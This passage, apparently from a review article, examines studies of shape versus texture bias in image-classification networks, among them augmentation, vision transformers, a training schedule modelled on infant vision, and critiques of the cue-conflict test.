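| All alterations, larger crops, longer training | ResNet-50 | 19.5 to 62.2 | 42.7 |

Choosing VGG-16 instead of AlexNet lowers shape bias by more than random cropping, which lowers it by 4.6 to 9.3 points in the four networks tested. The choice makes about as much difference as colour distortion, blur and noise combined. The gap appears in more than one training run. AlexNet scored 16 to 26 points above VGG-16 in the two software versions that Geirhos and colleagues measured, and 17 points above it when Hermann and colleagues tested the standard published weights.

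A strong combination of augmentations can move a single network further than any change of architecture that Hermann and colleagues measured, even without the longer training. This is clearer for shape match, which rose by 26.6 points over the whole series, while AlexNet and VGG-16 differ by only 8.8. However, not every change of augmentation matters more than every change of architecture.

Even this comparison is somewhat lopsided. Hermann and colleagues chose the alterations because each one raised shape bias, but nobody designed AlexNet or VGG-16 with shape bias in mind.

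Among 16 high-performing architectures trained with identical settings, including the same random flips and colour changes, the more accurate ones had a higher shape bias and a higher shape match. Texture match had no significant relationship with accuracy. Architecture therefore affects how much shape a network extracts even when the augmentation is fixed. The link between accuracy and shape bias may not extend beyond those 16 architectures, since AlexNet is much less accurate than VGG-16 but has a higher shape bias.

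### An architectural change meant to favour shape

A fairer comparison would include an architecture chosen to favour shape. *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation* (Sawada, Iwata and Okuda, 2026) proposes one that needs very little compute. Max-pooling slides a small window over a filter's responses and keeps only the largest value in each window. With a dilation of 2, the window skips every other position, so a 3 by 3 window draws its nine values from a 5 by 5 area. The wider area is meant to make the network rely more on global shape.

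The team took a trained ResNeXt-50, a relative of ResNet-50, and changed the dilation of its filters from 1 to 2. They kept the filter weights frozen and trained only the final layer on each of six small datasets. For comparison, they tested an existing network that had learned all its weights on ImageNet with a dilation of 3 in its 3 by 3 convolution filters.

| Pictures | Ordinary network (% correct) | Dilated max-pooling (% correct) | Dilated filters (% correct) |
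|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches | 54.5 | 53.6 | 57.6 |
| Silhouettes | 92.9 | 93.4 | 95.0 |
| Anime faces | 70.8 | 69.2 | 75.1 |
| Traffic signs | 84.7 | 86.4 | 85.8 |
| Textures | 46.6 | 42.9 | 46.8 |
| Dog breeds | 71.5 | 58.7 | 45.0 |

The evidence that dilated max-pooling shifts networks towards shape bias is thin, although Sawada and colleagues call the shift clear. They did not run the cue-conflict test, and accuracy rose on only two of the six datasets, with about 7 more of 1,400 silhouettes and 16 more of 953 traffic signs classified correctly. Accuracy fell on sketches, where a network that relied more on shape should have improved.

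The 12.8-point loss on dog breeds is inconclusive. The frozen later layers receive responses spaced differently from those they trained on, which could impair fine distinctions whatever cue the network uses. The dog photographs also come from ImageNet, which gave the ordinary network an unusual advantage on them.

The network with dilated filters is better evidence of a shift from texture to shape, because it gained on sketches, silhouettes, anime faces and traffic signs. But it did no worse than the ordinary network on textures, which would be surprising if it relied less on texture. Its 26.5-point drop on dog breeds might be explained equally well by a loss of fine detail. Neither network has a cue-conflict score, so neither can be compared with the 43 points from augmentation.

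### Vision transformers

Two studies in 2021 reported that vision transformers have a higher shape bias than convolutional networks. *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* (Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues, 2021) compared two models trained on ImageNet and found a higher shape bias in DeiT-S, a transformer with 22 million weights, than in ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 23 million.

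DeiT-S and ResNet-50 were about equal in size and training photographs but differed in augmentation. Naseer and colleagues note that transformers typically train with heavy augmentation, and in their robustness comparison they list DeiT-S as trained with augmentation and ResNet-50 as trained without it. Since augmentation alone can double ResNet-50's shape bias, the result doesn't show that attention caused the difference in shape bias.

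They also trained two transformers on Stylized-ImageNet, without augmentation because it made training unstable. DeiT-S reached a shape bias of 93% and the smaller DeiT-T reached 87%, compared with 81% for the ResNet-50 that Geirhos and colleagues trained on stylized pictures. The training again differed, as the ResNet-50 started from weights already trained on ordinary photographs and probably used random crops. Both could have lowered its shape bias. The transformers were also less accurate on ordinary photographs, with 52.5% for DeiT-S and 40.5% for DeiT-T, against 60.2% for the ResNet-50.

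To reduce that drawback, Naseer and colleagues gave the transformer two outputs. One learned the ordinary labels, and the other learned to imitate the stylized ResNet-50. In DeiT-S, the label output had a shape bias of 39% and an accuracy of 75.3%, while the imitating output had 47% and 67.7%. They conclude that a single transformer can have a high shape bias and a high texture bias at once. The eight-point gap is modest support for that claim, and both outputs still favoured texture. The result does show that two outputs of the same network can have different shape biases.

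Another of their experiments makes the transformers' scores harder to interpret. When the team cut photographs into tiles and shuffled them, DeiT networks kept more of their accuracy than convolutional networks did. Shuffling should hurt a network more if it relies on global shape, so some of the transformers' higher shape bias may come from local shape, which survives inside a tile.

*Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* (Tuli, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2021) compared four transformers with one ResNet-50, all trained on the same images from the full ImageNet collection and its usual 1,000-class subset. The transformers again had the higher shape bias, but the networks also differed in size and training recipe.

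Tuli and colleagues then trained the smallest transformer and the ResNet-50 further with rotation, cutout, a Sobel filter, blur, colour distortion and noise. Shape bias rose in both, so augmentation affects transformers in the same direction as convolutional networks. Accuracy fell slightly in both, more so in the ResNet-50. Because the two models had different training schedules, the experiment doesn't show which responds more strongly to augmentation.

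The team also checked whether the networks make the same mistakes as people, using Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A person and a network agree on an image when both get it right or both get it wrong. If each is right 60% of the time, they would agree on 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of images by chance. If they actually agree on 76%, kappa is (0.76 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52) = 0.5.

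Tuli and colleagues compared transformers and a ResNet-50 with people on cue-conflict images. The transformers agreed more with people on which images they got right or wrong, as measured by kappa, but the ResNet-50 was closer to people in which wrong answers it gave.

The further training raised the ResNet-50's shape bias but significantly lowered its kappa with people, so a network can evidently become more shape-biased without its mistakes becoming more like people's. By contrast, Geirhos and colleagues had found in 2020 that kappa rose with shape bias across four networks, from 0.066 at a shape bias of 20.5% to 0.195 at 81.4%.

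*Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (2021) reports that transformers using 32 by 32 pixel tiles identified more of the shapes in the cue-conflict images than those using 16 by 16 tiles, but did worse on ordinary photographs. Larger tiles may help with identifying shapes because they keep more of an object's shape in one piece, though the study didn't test this explanation.

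### Bigger networks and more photographs

Size and data are even harder to separate from augmentation. *Connecting metrics for shape-texture knowledge in computer vision* (2023) covers 624 ImageNet-trained networks with accuracies from 60% to 90% and shape biases from 10% to 60%. Accuracy correlated with shape bias at r = 0.45, so it accounts for about a fifth of the variation in shape bias (0.45² = 0.20). Most networks with a shape bias above 40% had an accuracy above 80%.

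The correlation depends on the model family. It was 0.78 among ResNeXt networks but only 0.22, and not statistically significant, among the original vision transformers. *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* found no simple benefit from size either. ResNets trained on JFT-300M, Google's set of about 300 million images, did not rank by size on the cue-conflict images, although they did in the study's other tests.

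The most accurate of the 624 networks, an EfficientNet-L2, also had the highest shape bias, at just over 60%. Hermann and colleagues got a similar figure, 62.2%, from ResNet-50, but with a loss of accuracy. *Connecting metrics for shape-texture knowledge in computer vision* therefore suggests that networks may approach human shape bias just by becoming more accurate, without special training.

This network is weak evidence that accuracy alone produces shape bias. It was trained with Noisy Student, in which one network labels extra photographs and a second network learns from those labels while random changes, including strong augmentation, disturb its training. The network was also very large, so its shape bias could come from its size, the extra photographs, the augmentation or all of them.

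An internal measure in the same study at least suggests that the trend isn't limited to the cue-conflict images. It used pairs of pictures that share either shape or texture, but not both, to estimate how many of a network's units respond consistently to each. The balance of shape units to texture units correlated with shape bias at 0.66, even though the pictures came from another dataset. The study also found a correlation of −0.91 between the numbers of shape and texture units and interpreted it as competition. Some of that trade-off is built in, because the method divides a fixed total of units among shape, texture and everything else.

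The finding that shape bias rises with accuracy seems to conflict with results from the 48 ResNet-50s that Gavrikov and Keuper collected, in which shape bias fell as accuracy rose. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern in their own ResNet-50s on the cue-conflict images. But when they kept the training similar and varied the architecture, networks that favoured shape were more accurate.

This need not be a contradiction, although Kim and colleagues regard it as one and count it against the cue-conflict test. A better architecture may extract more information about shape from the same pictures, while an augmentation that obscures texture may reduce accuracy on photographs in which texture is useful. Hermann and colleagues had already found both patterns with a single test.

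Another experiment by Kim and colleagues casts more doubt on the cue-conflict test. They quantized trained ResNets, reducing the numerical precision of the networks' calculations in steps from 32 bits to 2. Accuracy fell, but the cue-conflict score moved towards shape. Lower precision is unlikely to have made the networks better at recognising shape. The score, which is a ratio, probably rose because texture matches fell faster than shape matches.

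### Learning to generate pictures

A network that has to generate whole images can't rely on only a few convenient cues, so it might learn more about shape. BigBiGAN, the image-generating method that Hermann and colleagues tested, offers some support, with a shape bias 10 points higher than that of ordinary training on labels.

The difference also appeared in a vote among the most similar images. BigBiGAN matched only the shape for 15.9% of the cue-conflict images, compared with 4.3% for the network trained on labels. Texture matches were still more common for BigBiGAN, at 34.9%. Learning to generate images can therefore increase the use of shape without producing a shape-biased classifier.

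*Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) studies joint energy-based models, hybrids that learn both to label pictures and to estimate how probable a picture is. A setting called α controls the balance between the two goals. The paper describes generative models in general as leaning much more towards shape than traditional convolutional networks do, though the results varied a lot between kinds of object.

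A hybrid can also revise an image before classifying it, by repeatedly adjusting the pixels to make the image more probable under the model. With small values of α, this moved cue-conflict images towards their textures. With larger values, a few rounds of adjustment strengthened the shape bias. The balance between labelling and generating therefore affects the bias even within one family of models. The purely generative version gave erratic answers because the part that outputs labels was untrained.

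### Captions and class descriptions

Many newer image networks learn from captions instead of a fixed list of classes. In a CLIP-type model, an image network and a text network are trained together so that a photograph and its caption get similar numerical codes. Captions mostly describe objects and their actions, and rarely mention surface texture, so this training might favour shape.

Kim and colleagues tested three models from OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP trained on about 2 billion captioned images. They froze each model's image network and trained a simple classifier on top of it with ImageNet labels. On the cue-conflict images, two models showed no statistically significant bias toward shape over texture, and the third showed a weak one (p = 0.037). On Kim and colleagues' own test, all three showed a bias toward shape.

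The OpenCLIP models showed no clear preference between shape and texture, whereas an ordinary ResNet-50 chooses shape only roughly 20% of the time. Captions may explain the difference, but the OpenCLIP models are also transformers and were trained on more than a thousand times as many pictures. Kim and colleagues gave the same tests to three versions of DINOv2, which learned from 142 million images without captions. All three significantly preferred shape on the cue-conflict images, so language is evidently not necessary for a shape preference, at least in transformers trained on this much data.

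Gowda, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training*, come closer to isolating language, because their networks all train on the same labelled photographs. In the method they call explicit guidance, a frozen language model turns a written description of each class into a list of numbers. The image network then minimises

L = classification loss + λ × (1/N²) × ‖S_v − S_l‖²

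where N is the number of pictures in a batch. S_v is a table of how similar the image network's responses are for each pair of pictures, and S_l is the same table for the descriptions of their classes. If the descriptions of cats and dogs are more alike than those of cats and cars, the network has to arrange its responses to the photographs in the same way. λ sets how much this counts.

The other method, implicit guidance, inserts a frozen block from a language model between the image network and its final classifier. It adds no descriptions or extra loss.

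Gowda and colleagues made their own cue-conflict images from TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs. The ordinary network classified these mostly by texture, and both kinds of guidance made it rely much more on shape. Explicit guidance also raised accuracy on ordinary TinyImageNet photographs from 58.7% to 65.6%.

The result for implicit guidance is less certain because that network used a different optimiser (the rule for adjusting the weights) and learning rate, and Hermann and colleagues found that the learning rate alone can change shape bias. Explicit guidance doesn't require a change of optimiser, but its effect may not depend on language. The extra loss gives the network information about which classes resemble one another, and a table of similarities from a biological family tree or another image network could do the same. Training a network on such a table would show whether the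 words themselves matter.

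## Training on an infant's view of the world

The earlier experiments used the same augmentations throughout training. But newborns see a blurred, faint and nearly colourless world, and their sight improves over months and years. In 2025 Lu, Thorat, Cichy and Kietzmann, of Osnabrück University and the Freie Universität Berlin, turned this development into a training schedule called the developmental visual diet (DVD). The network starts on pictures degraded to resemble a newborn's view and gradually moves on to clear ones. A ResNet-50 trained this way reached a shape bias of up to 90% without any stylized pictures.

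### Blur, contrast and colour

The team gathered published measurements of human eyesight from birth to age 25. They fitted separate smooth curves for acuity (how fine a detail the eye can resolve), contrast sensitivity (how faint a difference in brightness it can detect) and colour vision. For any simulated age, the curves set how strongly the program degrades each training picture.

It imitates low acuity with Gaussian blur, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings. The reach of the blur, σ, is

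σ = 4 × (20/600) × w / (100 × x)

where w is the width of the picture in pixels and x is acuity on the optician's scale. A person with 20/600 vision has to stand 20 feet away to see what someone with normal sight sees from 600. For a picture 224 pixels wide, 20/600 vision gives a σ of about 9 pixels, which smears away nearly everything but large blobs. Normal 20/20 vision gives 0.3 pixels, which makes almost no difference.

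Low contrast sensitivity takes more steps. A picture can be written as a sum of wave patterns of light and dark, where broad waves carry the layout and narrow ones the fine detail. The program splits the picture into these waves, measures the power of each, and deletes every wave whose power is below a threshold:

T = P_max × β × (1 − C) / max(t/λ, 1)

P_max is the power of the strongest wave, C is contrast sensitivity as a fraction of its adult level, and t is age in months. The constants β and λ set how high the threshold starts and how fast it falls. If β is 0.0001 and C is close to 0, the program deletes every wave with less than a ten-thousandth of the strongest wave's power. The threshold has halved when C reaches 0.5, or fallen further if t is already larger than λ, and it is zero when C is 1. The program then adds the remaining waves back together.

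For colour, it mixes the picture with a grey copy:

new picture = (1 − S) × grey picture + S × colour picture

S rises from 0 for a newborn to 1 for an adult.

### From months to training passes

Every network trained for 300 passes through the pictures. A setting called α fixes how many months the simulated age advances in each pass. At one month per pass, the network reaches age 25 at the end of training. At four months per pass, it reaches that age after 75 passes and trains on clear pictures from then on.

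The main results come from ecoset, a collection of 1.5 million photographs in 565 everyday categories. The team report three versions of the diet, DVD-P, DVD-B and DVD-S, which differ in α, β and λ.

| Training of ResNet-50 | Months per pass (α) | Passes to reach age 25 | β | λ | Shape bias (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | – | – | – | – | 34 |
| DVD-P | 4 | 75 | 0.0004 | 50 | 70 |
| DVD-B | 2 | 150 | 0.0001 | 150 | 83 |
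| DVD-S | 1 | 300 | 0.0001 | 100 | 90 |

Shape bias rose with the length of the simulated childhood, but β and λ changed too, so the length may not be the only reason. DVD-P doubled the shape bias and was slightly more accurate than the baseline on ordinary photographs (65.03% against 62.99%). DVD-B lost about 4.3 points of accuracy. Only DVD-P, the mildest version, avoided a loss of accuracy, although a press report, Infobae's *Un modelo de IA inspirado en el desarrollo infantil* (2026), describes the method as having no such loss.

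These shape biases are medians over the 16 categories of cue-conflict images, whereas Geirhos and colleagues pooled the images. The two methods can give very different results. If a network scored 90% in nine categories and 20% in the other seven, its median would be 90%, but its pooled score would be about 59% if each category contributed equally. So DVD-S's 90% isn't directly comparable with the 95.9% for people or the 81% for the network trained on Stylized-ImageNet.

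The comparison with the ordinary ResNet-50 is fairer. The team trained both networks with otherwise identical augmentations, including some blur and loss of colour, and avoided small crops because they expected these to hide global structure. Neither the absence of small crops nor the occasional blur can therefore explain the gap between 34% and 83%.

### Does the order matter?

The diet contains many degraded images, so it might work simply as strong augmentation, regardless of the order of its stages. To check, the team trained networks on the DVD-B stages in random order. Networks trained in chronological order had a higher shape bias than these from a simulated age of 20 months onwards, averaged over three training runs of each kind.

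They also gave more shape answers and fewer texture answers during the middle and later parts of training, so the higher shape bias doesn't come only from a loss of texture answers. Chronological training ends on clear pictures, which look more like the test images than blurred ones do. That advantage should help with texture too, but texture answers fell.

In the chronological DVD-B network, a strong shape bias appeared within about ten passes and largely persisted as the pictures became clearer. This is a little surprising, because a network that used whichever cue was most reliable should drift back towards texture once the fur and bark were visible again. Features learned early seem to stay in use, perhaps because they already classify most of the pictures and leave little error for new features to correct.

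Ten passes at two months each is 20 months, and the team note that children show a shape bias by about age two. The match is weak evidence of a shared mechanism, because α is a free setting. If each pass had counted as four months and the bias had still appeared after ten passes, the simulated child would have been over three.

### Contrast alone, blur alone

Most earlier work on infant-like training focused on blur. Lu and colleagues trained a network with each of the three alterations alone, with each pair, and with all three. Blur alone gave a shape bias of 41%, only 7 points above the ordinary network, while the contrast threshold alone gave 73%. All three gave 85%.

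The team say that contrast alone matches the full diet, but the 12-point gap suggests this somewhat overstates the result. They trained only one network per condition, so the gap is uncertain, and small differences such as the 7 points for blur could be partly due to chance. The 32-point difference between contrast and blur is harder to attribute to chance.

They explain this by what each alteration removes. Blur removes fine detail of any strength, while the contrast threshold removes weak waves, both fine and broad. They argue that weak broad waves carry little beyond uniform texture and that strong ones carry the overall structure. Contrast sensitivity also matures more slowly than acuity, so the network trains for longer without the weak waves.

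That last point makes the comparison hard to interpret. In photographs, fine detail usually has much less power than the broad layout, so deleting weak waves also removes a lot of fine detail. The contrast runs may have gained partly because they suppressed texture for longer. If so, blurring the images more strongly or for longer might have worked nearly as well. A fair test would match how much detail each alteration removes over the whole of training.

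The team also tuned the contrast alteration differently from the others. They tried several values of α, β and λ on a smaller version of ecoset, comparing accuracy with shape bias, and β and λ affect only contrast. The blur followed the human measurements, and the team did not adjust its strength in this way. This difference weakens the inference that contrast sensitivity matters most in human development, though it doesn't make the 73% wrong. The team got similar results when they replaced the sharp cut-off with smoother ones, and when they let sensitivity vary with the fineness of the pattern, as it does in people, so the exact form of the threshold doesn't seem to be crucial.

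### Noise, snow and deliberate attacks

DVD-trained networks were also about twice as accurate as the ordinary network on pictures with severe noise, blur or bad weather, and three to four times as accurate on pictures with damage such as heavy compression or missing pixels. Accuracy rose from 11% to 39% against the strongest setting of projected gradient descent, a method that builds up tiny harmful pixel changes over many steps.

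A network trained on blurred images should be expected to do better on them. The gain on noisy images is more interesting because the training did not include noise. It could come from greater use of shape, as the team believe. But random noise adds a little power at every spatial frequency, and a network whose early training images lacked weak frequency components may have learned to give them little weight. That would protect it from noise whether or not it used shape. The separate runs fit either explanation, because the contrast threshold contributed most to both robustness and shape bias, while blur and colour helped mainly with blurred and compressed images.

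### Shapes hidden in scenes

Networks can score well on cue-conflict images by using local parts, so the team added a harder test, IllusionBench. It contains 6,874 pictures of scenes, such as a market, a forest or a bank of clouds, whose elements are arranged to form one of 16 objects, such as a panda or a teapot. Each element on its own shows only part of the scene, such as a stall or a tree. The network can choose any of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and the team check whether its answer belongs to the hidden object, the scene or neither.

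The DVD-trained network named the hidden object in 36.21% of the pictures, compared with 8.71% for the ordinary network. A ResNet-50 trained on stylized pictures did poorly, despite its high score on cue-conflict images. The team conclude that a high shape bias on the usual test doesn't guarantee that a network uses shape in the wider sense. This is good evidence for the complaint about the cue-conflict score, because two ways of raising that score had very different effects on a second test.

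It is less clear how the successful network recognised the hidden objects. Hidden figures like these often stand out when a person squints, because blurring removes details such as the stalls and leaves the large patches of light and dark. A network that spent much of its training on pictures without fine detail is well prepared to use those patches. It may be recognising a coarse outline, which is more than local texture but doesn't require working out how separate parts are arranged. It still missed nearly two-thirds of the hidden objects.

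The team report that their network beat large multimodal models, which take both pictures and text, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout. Newer models have since replaced all three. The instructions asked these models to classify the image with one label and didn't mention a hidden object, so naming the scene was a reasonable answer. The test measured what they named first, and they might have found more of the shapes if told to look.

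*Kleine KI-Modelle sehen robuster*, a German trade report on the study from AP Verlag, gives Lu's example of how ordinary networks differ from people. The networks classify a picture of a bear made up of bottles as bottles, while people call it a bear. This is one of the awkward cases in which the "texture" consists of small objects with shapes of their own.

### Other networks, and how far the infant comparison goes

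The diet raised shape bias in eight more architectures (six convolutional networks and two vision transformers) and on three training sets (ecoset, its smaller version and ImageNet). It also worked with two methods that learn without labels. The team chose the settings on the smaller ecoset and did not retune them for these tests, which makes the results more convincing. But most of the results come from a single trained network per condition.

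Infobae quotes Kietzmann as calling the method a small-scale alternative to making models bigger, since it only preprocesses the training images and hardly slows training. The results support his claim for shape bias and for the kinds of image damage the team tested.

The team call the contrast alteration an approximate abstraction and don't claim to have modelled infant vision. They also don't equate a pass through the training set with any amount of a baby's waking time. The network learned from over a million separate photographs, labelled in most runs, whereas a baby watches a few rooms and faces in continuous motion. The team suggest that poor early sight may establish the preference for shape in humans too, but a result in networks shows only that this is possible.

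### Earlier training on blur

The small effect of blur alone agrees with most earlier work. In tests by Hermann and colleagues, fixed blur added only about 4 to 6 points to ResNet-50's shape bias. *Potential role of developmental experience in the emergence of the parvo-magno distinction* summarizes other studies in which training that included strong blur increased the use of global shape. Mixing blurred and clear pictures, or moving from blurred to clear, increased shape bias more modestly.

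Blur strength varies considerably between studies. In *Improved modeling of human vision by incorporating robustness to blur*, the strong-blur networks trained on images with a σ of 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 pixels, each equally often and in no particular order. A later blur-only schedule, in *Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations* (2025), uses a σ of 2 for 13 epochs and 1 for 27, then clear images for the remaining 160. A study that uses such mild and brief blur could easily find a smaller effect than one that uses strong blur throughout training.

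*Blurred Images Lead to Bad Local Minima* (2019) found no benefit from starting with blur. It compared a network trained for 250 passes on blurred pictures and then 250 on clear ones with a network trained for 500 passes on clear ones. Both schedules shrank half of the clear pictures to imitate distant objects. The network that never trained on blur was at least as accurate at every size of test picture. However, the study measured accuracy, and a network can gain shape bias while losing accuracy, as DVD-B did.

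Jinsi, Henderson and Tarr (2023) viewed early blur more favourably in *Early experience with low-pass filtered images facilitates visual category learning*. They varied whether there was blur, how quickly it cleared and whether the pictures had colour, and they also trained on ecoset. *Computationally Probing the Role of Time‐Limited Neuronal Plasticity in Early Visual Development* reaches an intermediate conclusion. It trained AlexNet with four schedules and describes the advantages of going from blurred to clear pictures as incomplete. The networks trained only on clear pictures did well on clear pictures but poorly on blurred ones.

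It is also doubtful that human vision simply goes from blurred to clear. *Does training with blurred images bring convolutional neural networks closer to humans* points out that things out of focus or at the edge of vision look blurred at any age. For acuity, then, training on a mixture of blurred and clear pictures throughout may resemble human experience as closely as training on blurred pictures first.

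No independent group seems to have replicated the full diet yet. The closest work is *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes* (Cai, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which trained networks without labels on videos of single objects. Colour increased in five stages while the blur's σ fell from 4 to 0, and the networks also learned to give neighbouring video frames similar codes. The networks became more robust to damaged pictures. This supports the idea of starting with degraded pictures, but the schedule had no contrast threshold, so the study did not test Lu and colleagues' most surprising finding.

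## Two later tests that dispute the texture finding

The infant-style training schedule raised ResNet-50's shape bias to 90%, but that score, like most of the earlier ones, was measured on the cue-conflict images that Geirhos and colleagues made in 2018. Two recent studies argue that these images are a poor test of which cues a network uses, and each offers a replacement. An ordinary ResNet-50 depends much more on local shape than on texture in the test by Burgert and colleagues, and responds about equally to shape and texture in the test by Kim and colleagues.

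### What the cue-conflict images contain

Burgert and colleagues make three objections to the 2018 experiment. The first is that style transfer copies the colours of the source picture and pieces of its contours along with its texture. For example, one image combines the shape of a boat with the texture of chairs, and a network that answers "chair" may have recognised part of a chair.

They also object that style transfer covers the background as well as the object, so the texture fills the whole picture while the shape takes up only part of it. Since a convolutional network adds up evidence over all positions, this gives texture an advantage it wouldn't have in a photograph of a cat on a sofa.

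The last objection is that the human participants answered by clicking on icons that showed the outlines of objects. Someone who noticed both a cat's shape and an elephant's skin may have picked the cat because its icon looked more like the picture. This is plausible, but none of these studies repeated the cue-conflict experiment with words instead of icons, so the size of the effect is unknown.

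Kim and colleagues provide some evidence for the first objection. They compared networks' accuracy on each class in the cue-conflict images with their accuracy on the same class in silhouettes and line drawings. Accuracy on the cue-conflict shapes correlated with accuracy on line drawings but hardly with accuracy on silhouettes, so the images mostly test local contours. Accuracy on the cue-conflict textures also correlated with these measures of shape, as one would expect if the textures contained some shape information.

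They also asked 22 people to name both the shape and the texture in each image. The participants got 78% of the shapes right but 42% of the textures. Agreement between participants, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture.

Hard-to-identify textures therefore probably explain part of why people got only 14.2% right when Geirhos and colleagues told them to answer by texture. But Kim's participants got about three times as many right (42%), so the people in the Geirhos study may also have struggled to ignore the shape. The comparison is rough because Kim's participants had first studied three sample pictures of each class.

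### Fading out the background

Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022), in *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, had already raised the objections about the background and the icons, and tested the one about the background. They covered everything outside the object with a white layer, at six opacity levels from fully transparent to fully opaque. At full opacity, the cat still had elephant skin, but the area around it was blank.

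Their procedure imitates the "dax" experiment with children. Each trial uses three pictures: an anchor, one with the anchor's shape but a different texture, and one with the anchor's texture but a different shape. The researchers feed each picture to the network separately, record the network's responses just before the final layer, and measure which of the other two pictures produces responses more like the anchor's. Shape bias is the share of all trials in which the picture with the anchor's shape is the closer match, so 50% is an even split.

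With the full textured background, an ordinary ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 2%, compared with roughly 20% in the usual test. With a white background, it slightly favoured shape. The vision transformers reached 70% to 80%. A ResNet-50 trained without labels by DINO, a method that uses blur and colour changes, reached nearly 100%.

However, ten untrained ResNet-50s also had a strong shape bias on average. The outlines of the anchor and the picture with the same shape were in the same place, so even a network that had learned nothing could match them by overlap. Tartaglini and colleagues therefore placed the objects at random positions and varied their size. All the networks still chose the picture with the same shape more than half the time, though the results varied more.

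The white background also gives the object a sharp outline that the original images often lack, so part of the shift may come from making the shape easier to detect rather than from removing surplus texture. Either way, the experiment shows that the background has a large effect on the score.

A final experiment used 16 simple unfamiliar shapes and 16 unfamiliar textures, which is closer to the dax test given to children. Shape bias was lower overall, and some networks favoured texture when the objects were large. But when the shapes were at random positions, untrained ResNet-50s had a shape bias close to 50%, and the ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet had a higher one. Training on ordinary photographs had apparently made the network more sensitive to shape, at least for these objects.

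Geirhos and colleagues and Baker's team also confined textures to silhouettes, but they filled the outlines with pieces of other pictures and found more texture answers than Tartaglini and colleagues did. Tartaglini's team suggests that such filling erases the object's inner contours and can introduce recognisable parts of another object. Their own pictures kept the inner contours that style transfer had preserved. How much a network seems to favour shape therefore depends on details of how the test pictures are made.

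### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues avoid conflicting cues altogether. They weaken one cue in an ordinary photograph and measure how much accuracy the network loses, which gives its feature reliance on that cue. They used four alterations:

- To disrupt global shape, they cut the picture into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the squares. Each square is about 75 pixels wide, large enough to hold a head or a wheel.
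- To disrupt local shape, they did the same with a 6 by 6 grid. These squares are about 37 pixels wide, so the cuts go through many of the parts as well.
- To weaken texture, they applied a bilateral filter. It replaces each pixel with an average of its neighbours but gives little weight to neighbours of a very different colour, so it smooths fur while leaving the edge between a dark cat and a pale wall fairly sharp.
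- To remove colour, they converted the picture to greyscale.

The test set had 800 ImageNet photographs, 50 for each of 16 everyday categories. Twenty people saw each photograph once, for 200 milliseconds, in one of five versions (the original or one of the four alterations). They then chose a category name from an alphabetical grid or clicked a button marked "not clear". Using names removes the problem with the icons.

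The table shows accuracy on the altered pictures as a percentage of accuracy on the originals.

| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture weakened | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| EfficientNet | 87.0 | 24.0 | 89.2 | 98.7 |
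| Vision transformer (ViT) | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| Vision transformer (DeiT) | 93.8 | 73.0 | 92.6 | 96.9 |
| Vision transformer (CLIP) | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

The ordinary ResNet-50 kept 79.5% of its accuracy when the filter weakened texture, but only 27.6% when the researchers shuffled the small squares. Shuffling the small squares also reduced people's accuracy the most, though far less than it reduced the network's. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape and are not inherently biased towards texture.

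Modern training more than doubled ResNet-50's score on the small squares, to 61.8%, so its architecture does not force it to depend so heavily on intact parts. But EfficientNet scored only 24.0%, even though its training included strong augmentation and about 300 million extra photographs. It also had the lowest accuracy of all the tested networks on the unaltered pictures, 85.6%, so something about the set-up may not have suited it.

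CLIP, which learned from captions, came closest to people. The researchers suggest that language supervision is the reason, but DeiT, which trained only on ImageNet, kept 73.0%, so most of CLIP's advantage over the ordinary ResNet-50 doesn't seem to require captions.

### Unequal doses

The comparison's main weakness is that the filter weakens texture much less than shuffling disrupts shape. Burgert and colleagues measured both effects on 800 photographs. They estimated texture from the variation in brightness within small windows and the amount of fine detail. They estimated shape from how well the edges still matched those in the original photograph.

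The bilateral filter left about 52% of the texture and 80% of the shape, while the small squares left 100% of the texture and about 18% of the shape. The researchers were therefore comparing the loss of about half the texture with the loss of more than four-fifths of the shape. A stronger filter might have lowered the 79.5% considerably, but it would also have done more damage to shape. Gaussian blur, for example, left 35% of the texture but only 66% of the shape. The researchers acknowledge that no alteration can completely remove one cue without affecting the other.

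They also trained ResNet-50s on aerial and satellite pictures, with only random crops and flips as augmentation. The same kind of filter caused large losses in performance on all five datasets, which makes sense because fields and residential areas differ mainly in surface pattern. On medical pictures, removing colour did the most damage in most of the datasets. The aerial results suggest that the filter is strong enough to reveal a reliance on texture, so its weak effect on everyday photographs is not just a failure of the method. However, aerial textures may be finer and easier to filter out.

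The choice of photographs also matters. The researchers picked those that a ResNet-50 had classified most confidently and added others by hand for three categories that had too few. A confident answer probably means that several cues agree, so the network can lose one and still classify the picture correctly. On all 1,000 ImageNet classes, average retained accuracy fell to 62% with texture weakened and 24% with local shape disrupted. The loss from weakening texture was nearly twice as large as in the main test.

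The finer labels probably contribute to this. The classes that depended unusually heavily on texture included the Chesapeake Bay retriever, which a network has to tell apart from other retrievers, whereas the 16-category test only required the answer "dog". Still, local shape mattered more than texture in 88% of the 1,000 classes, so the order of the two cues seems fairly robust even if the size of the gap is not.

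The scoring rule also widened the gap somewhat. A network was marked correct only if it gave the right category a total probability above 50%, while people only had to click on the right word. Taking the highest-scoring category as the network's answer instead raised ResNet-50's result on the small squares from 27.6% to 36.1%, and its result with weakened texture from 79.5% to 84.0%.

### Cuts, grid lines and familiar rectangles

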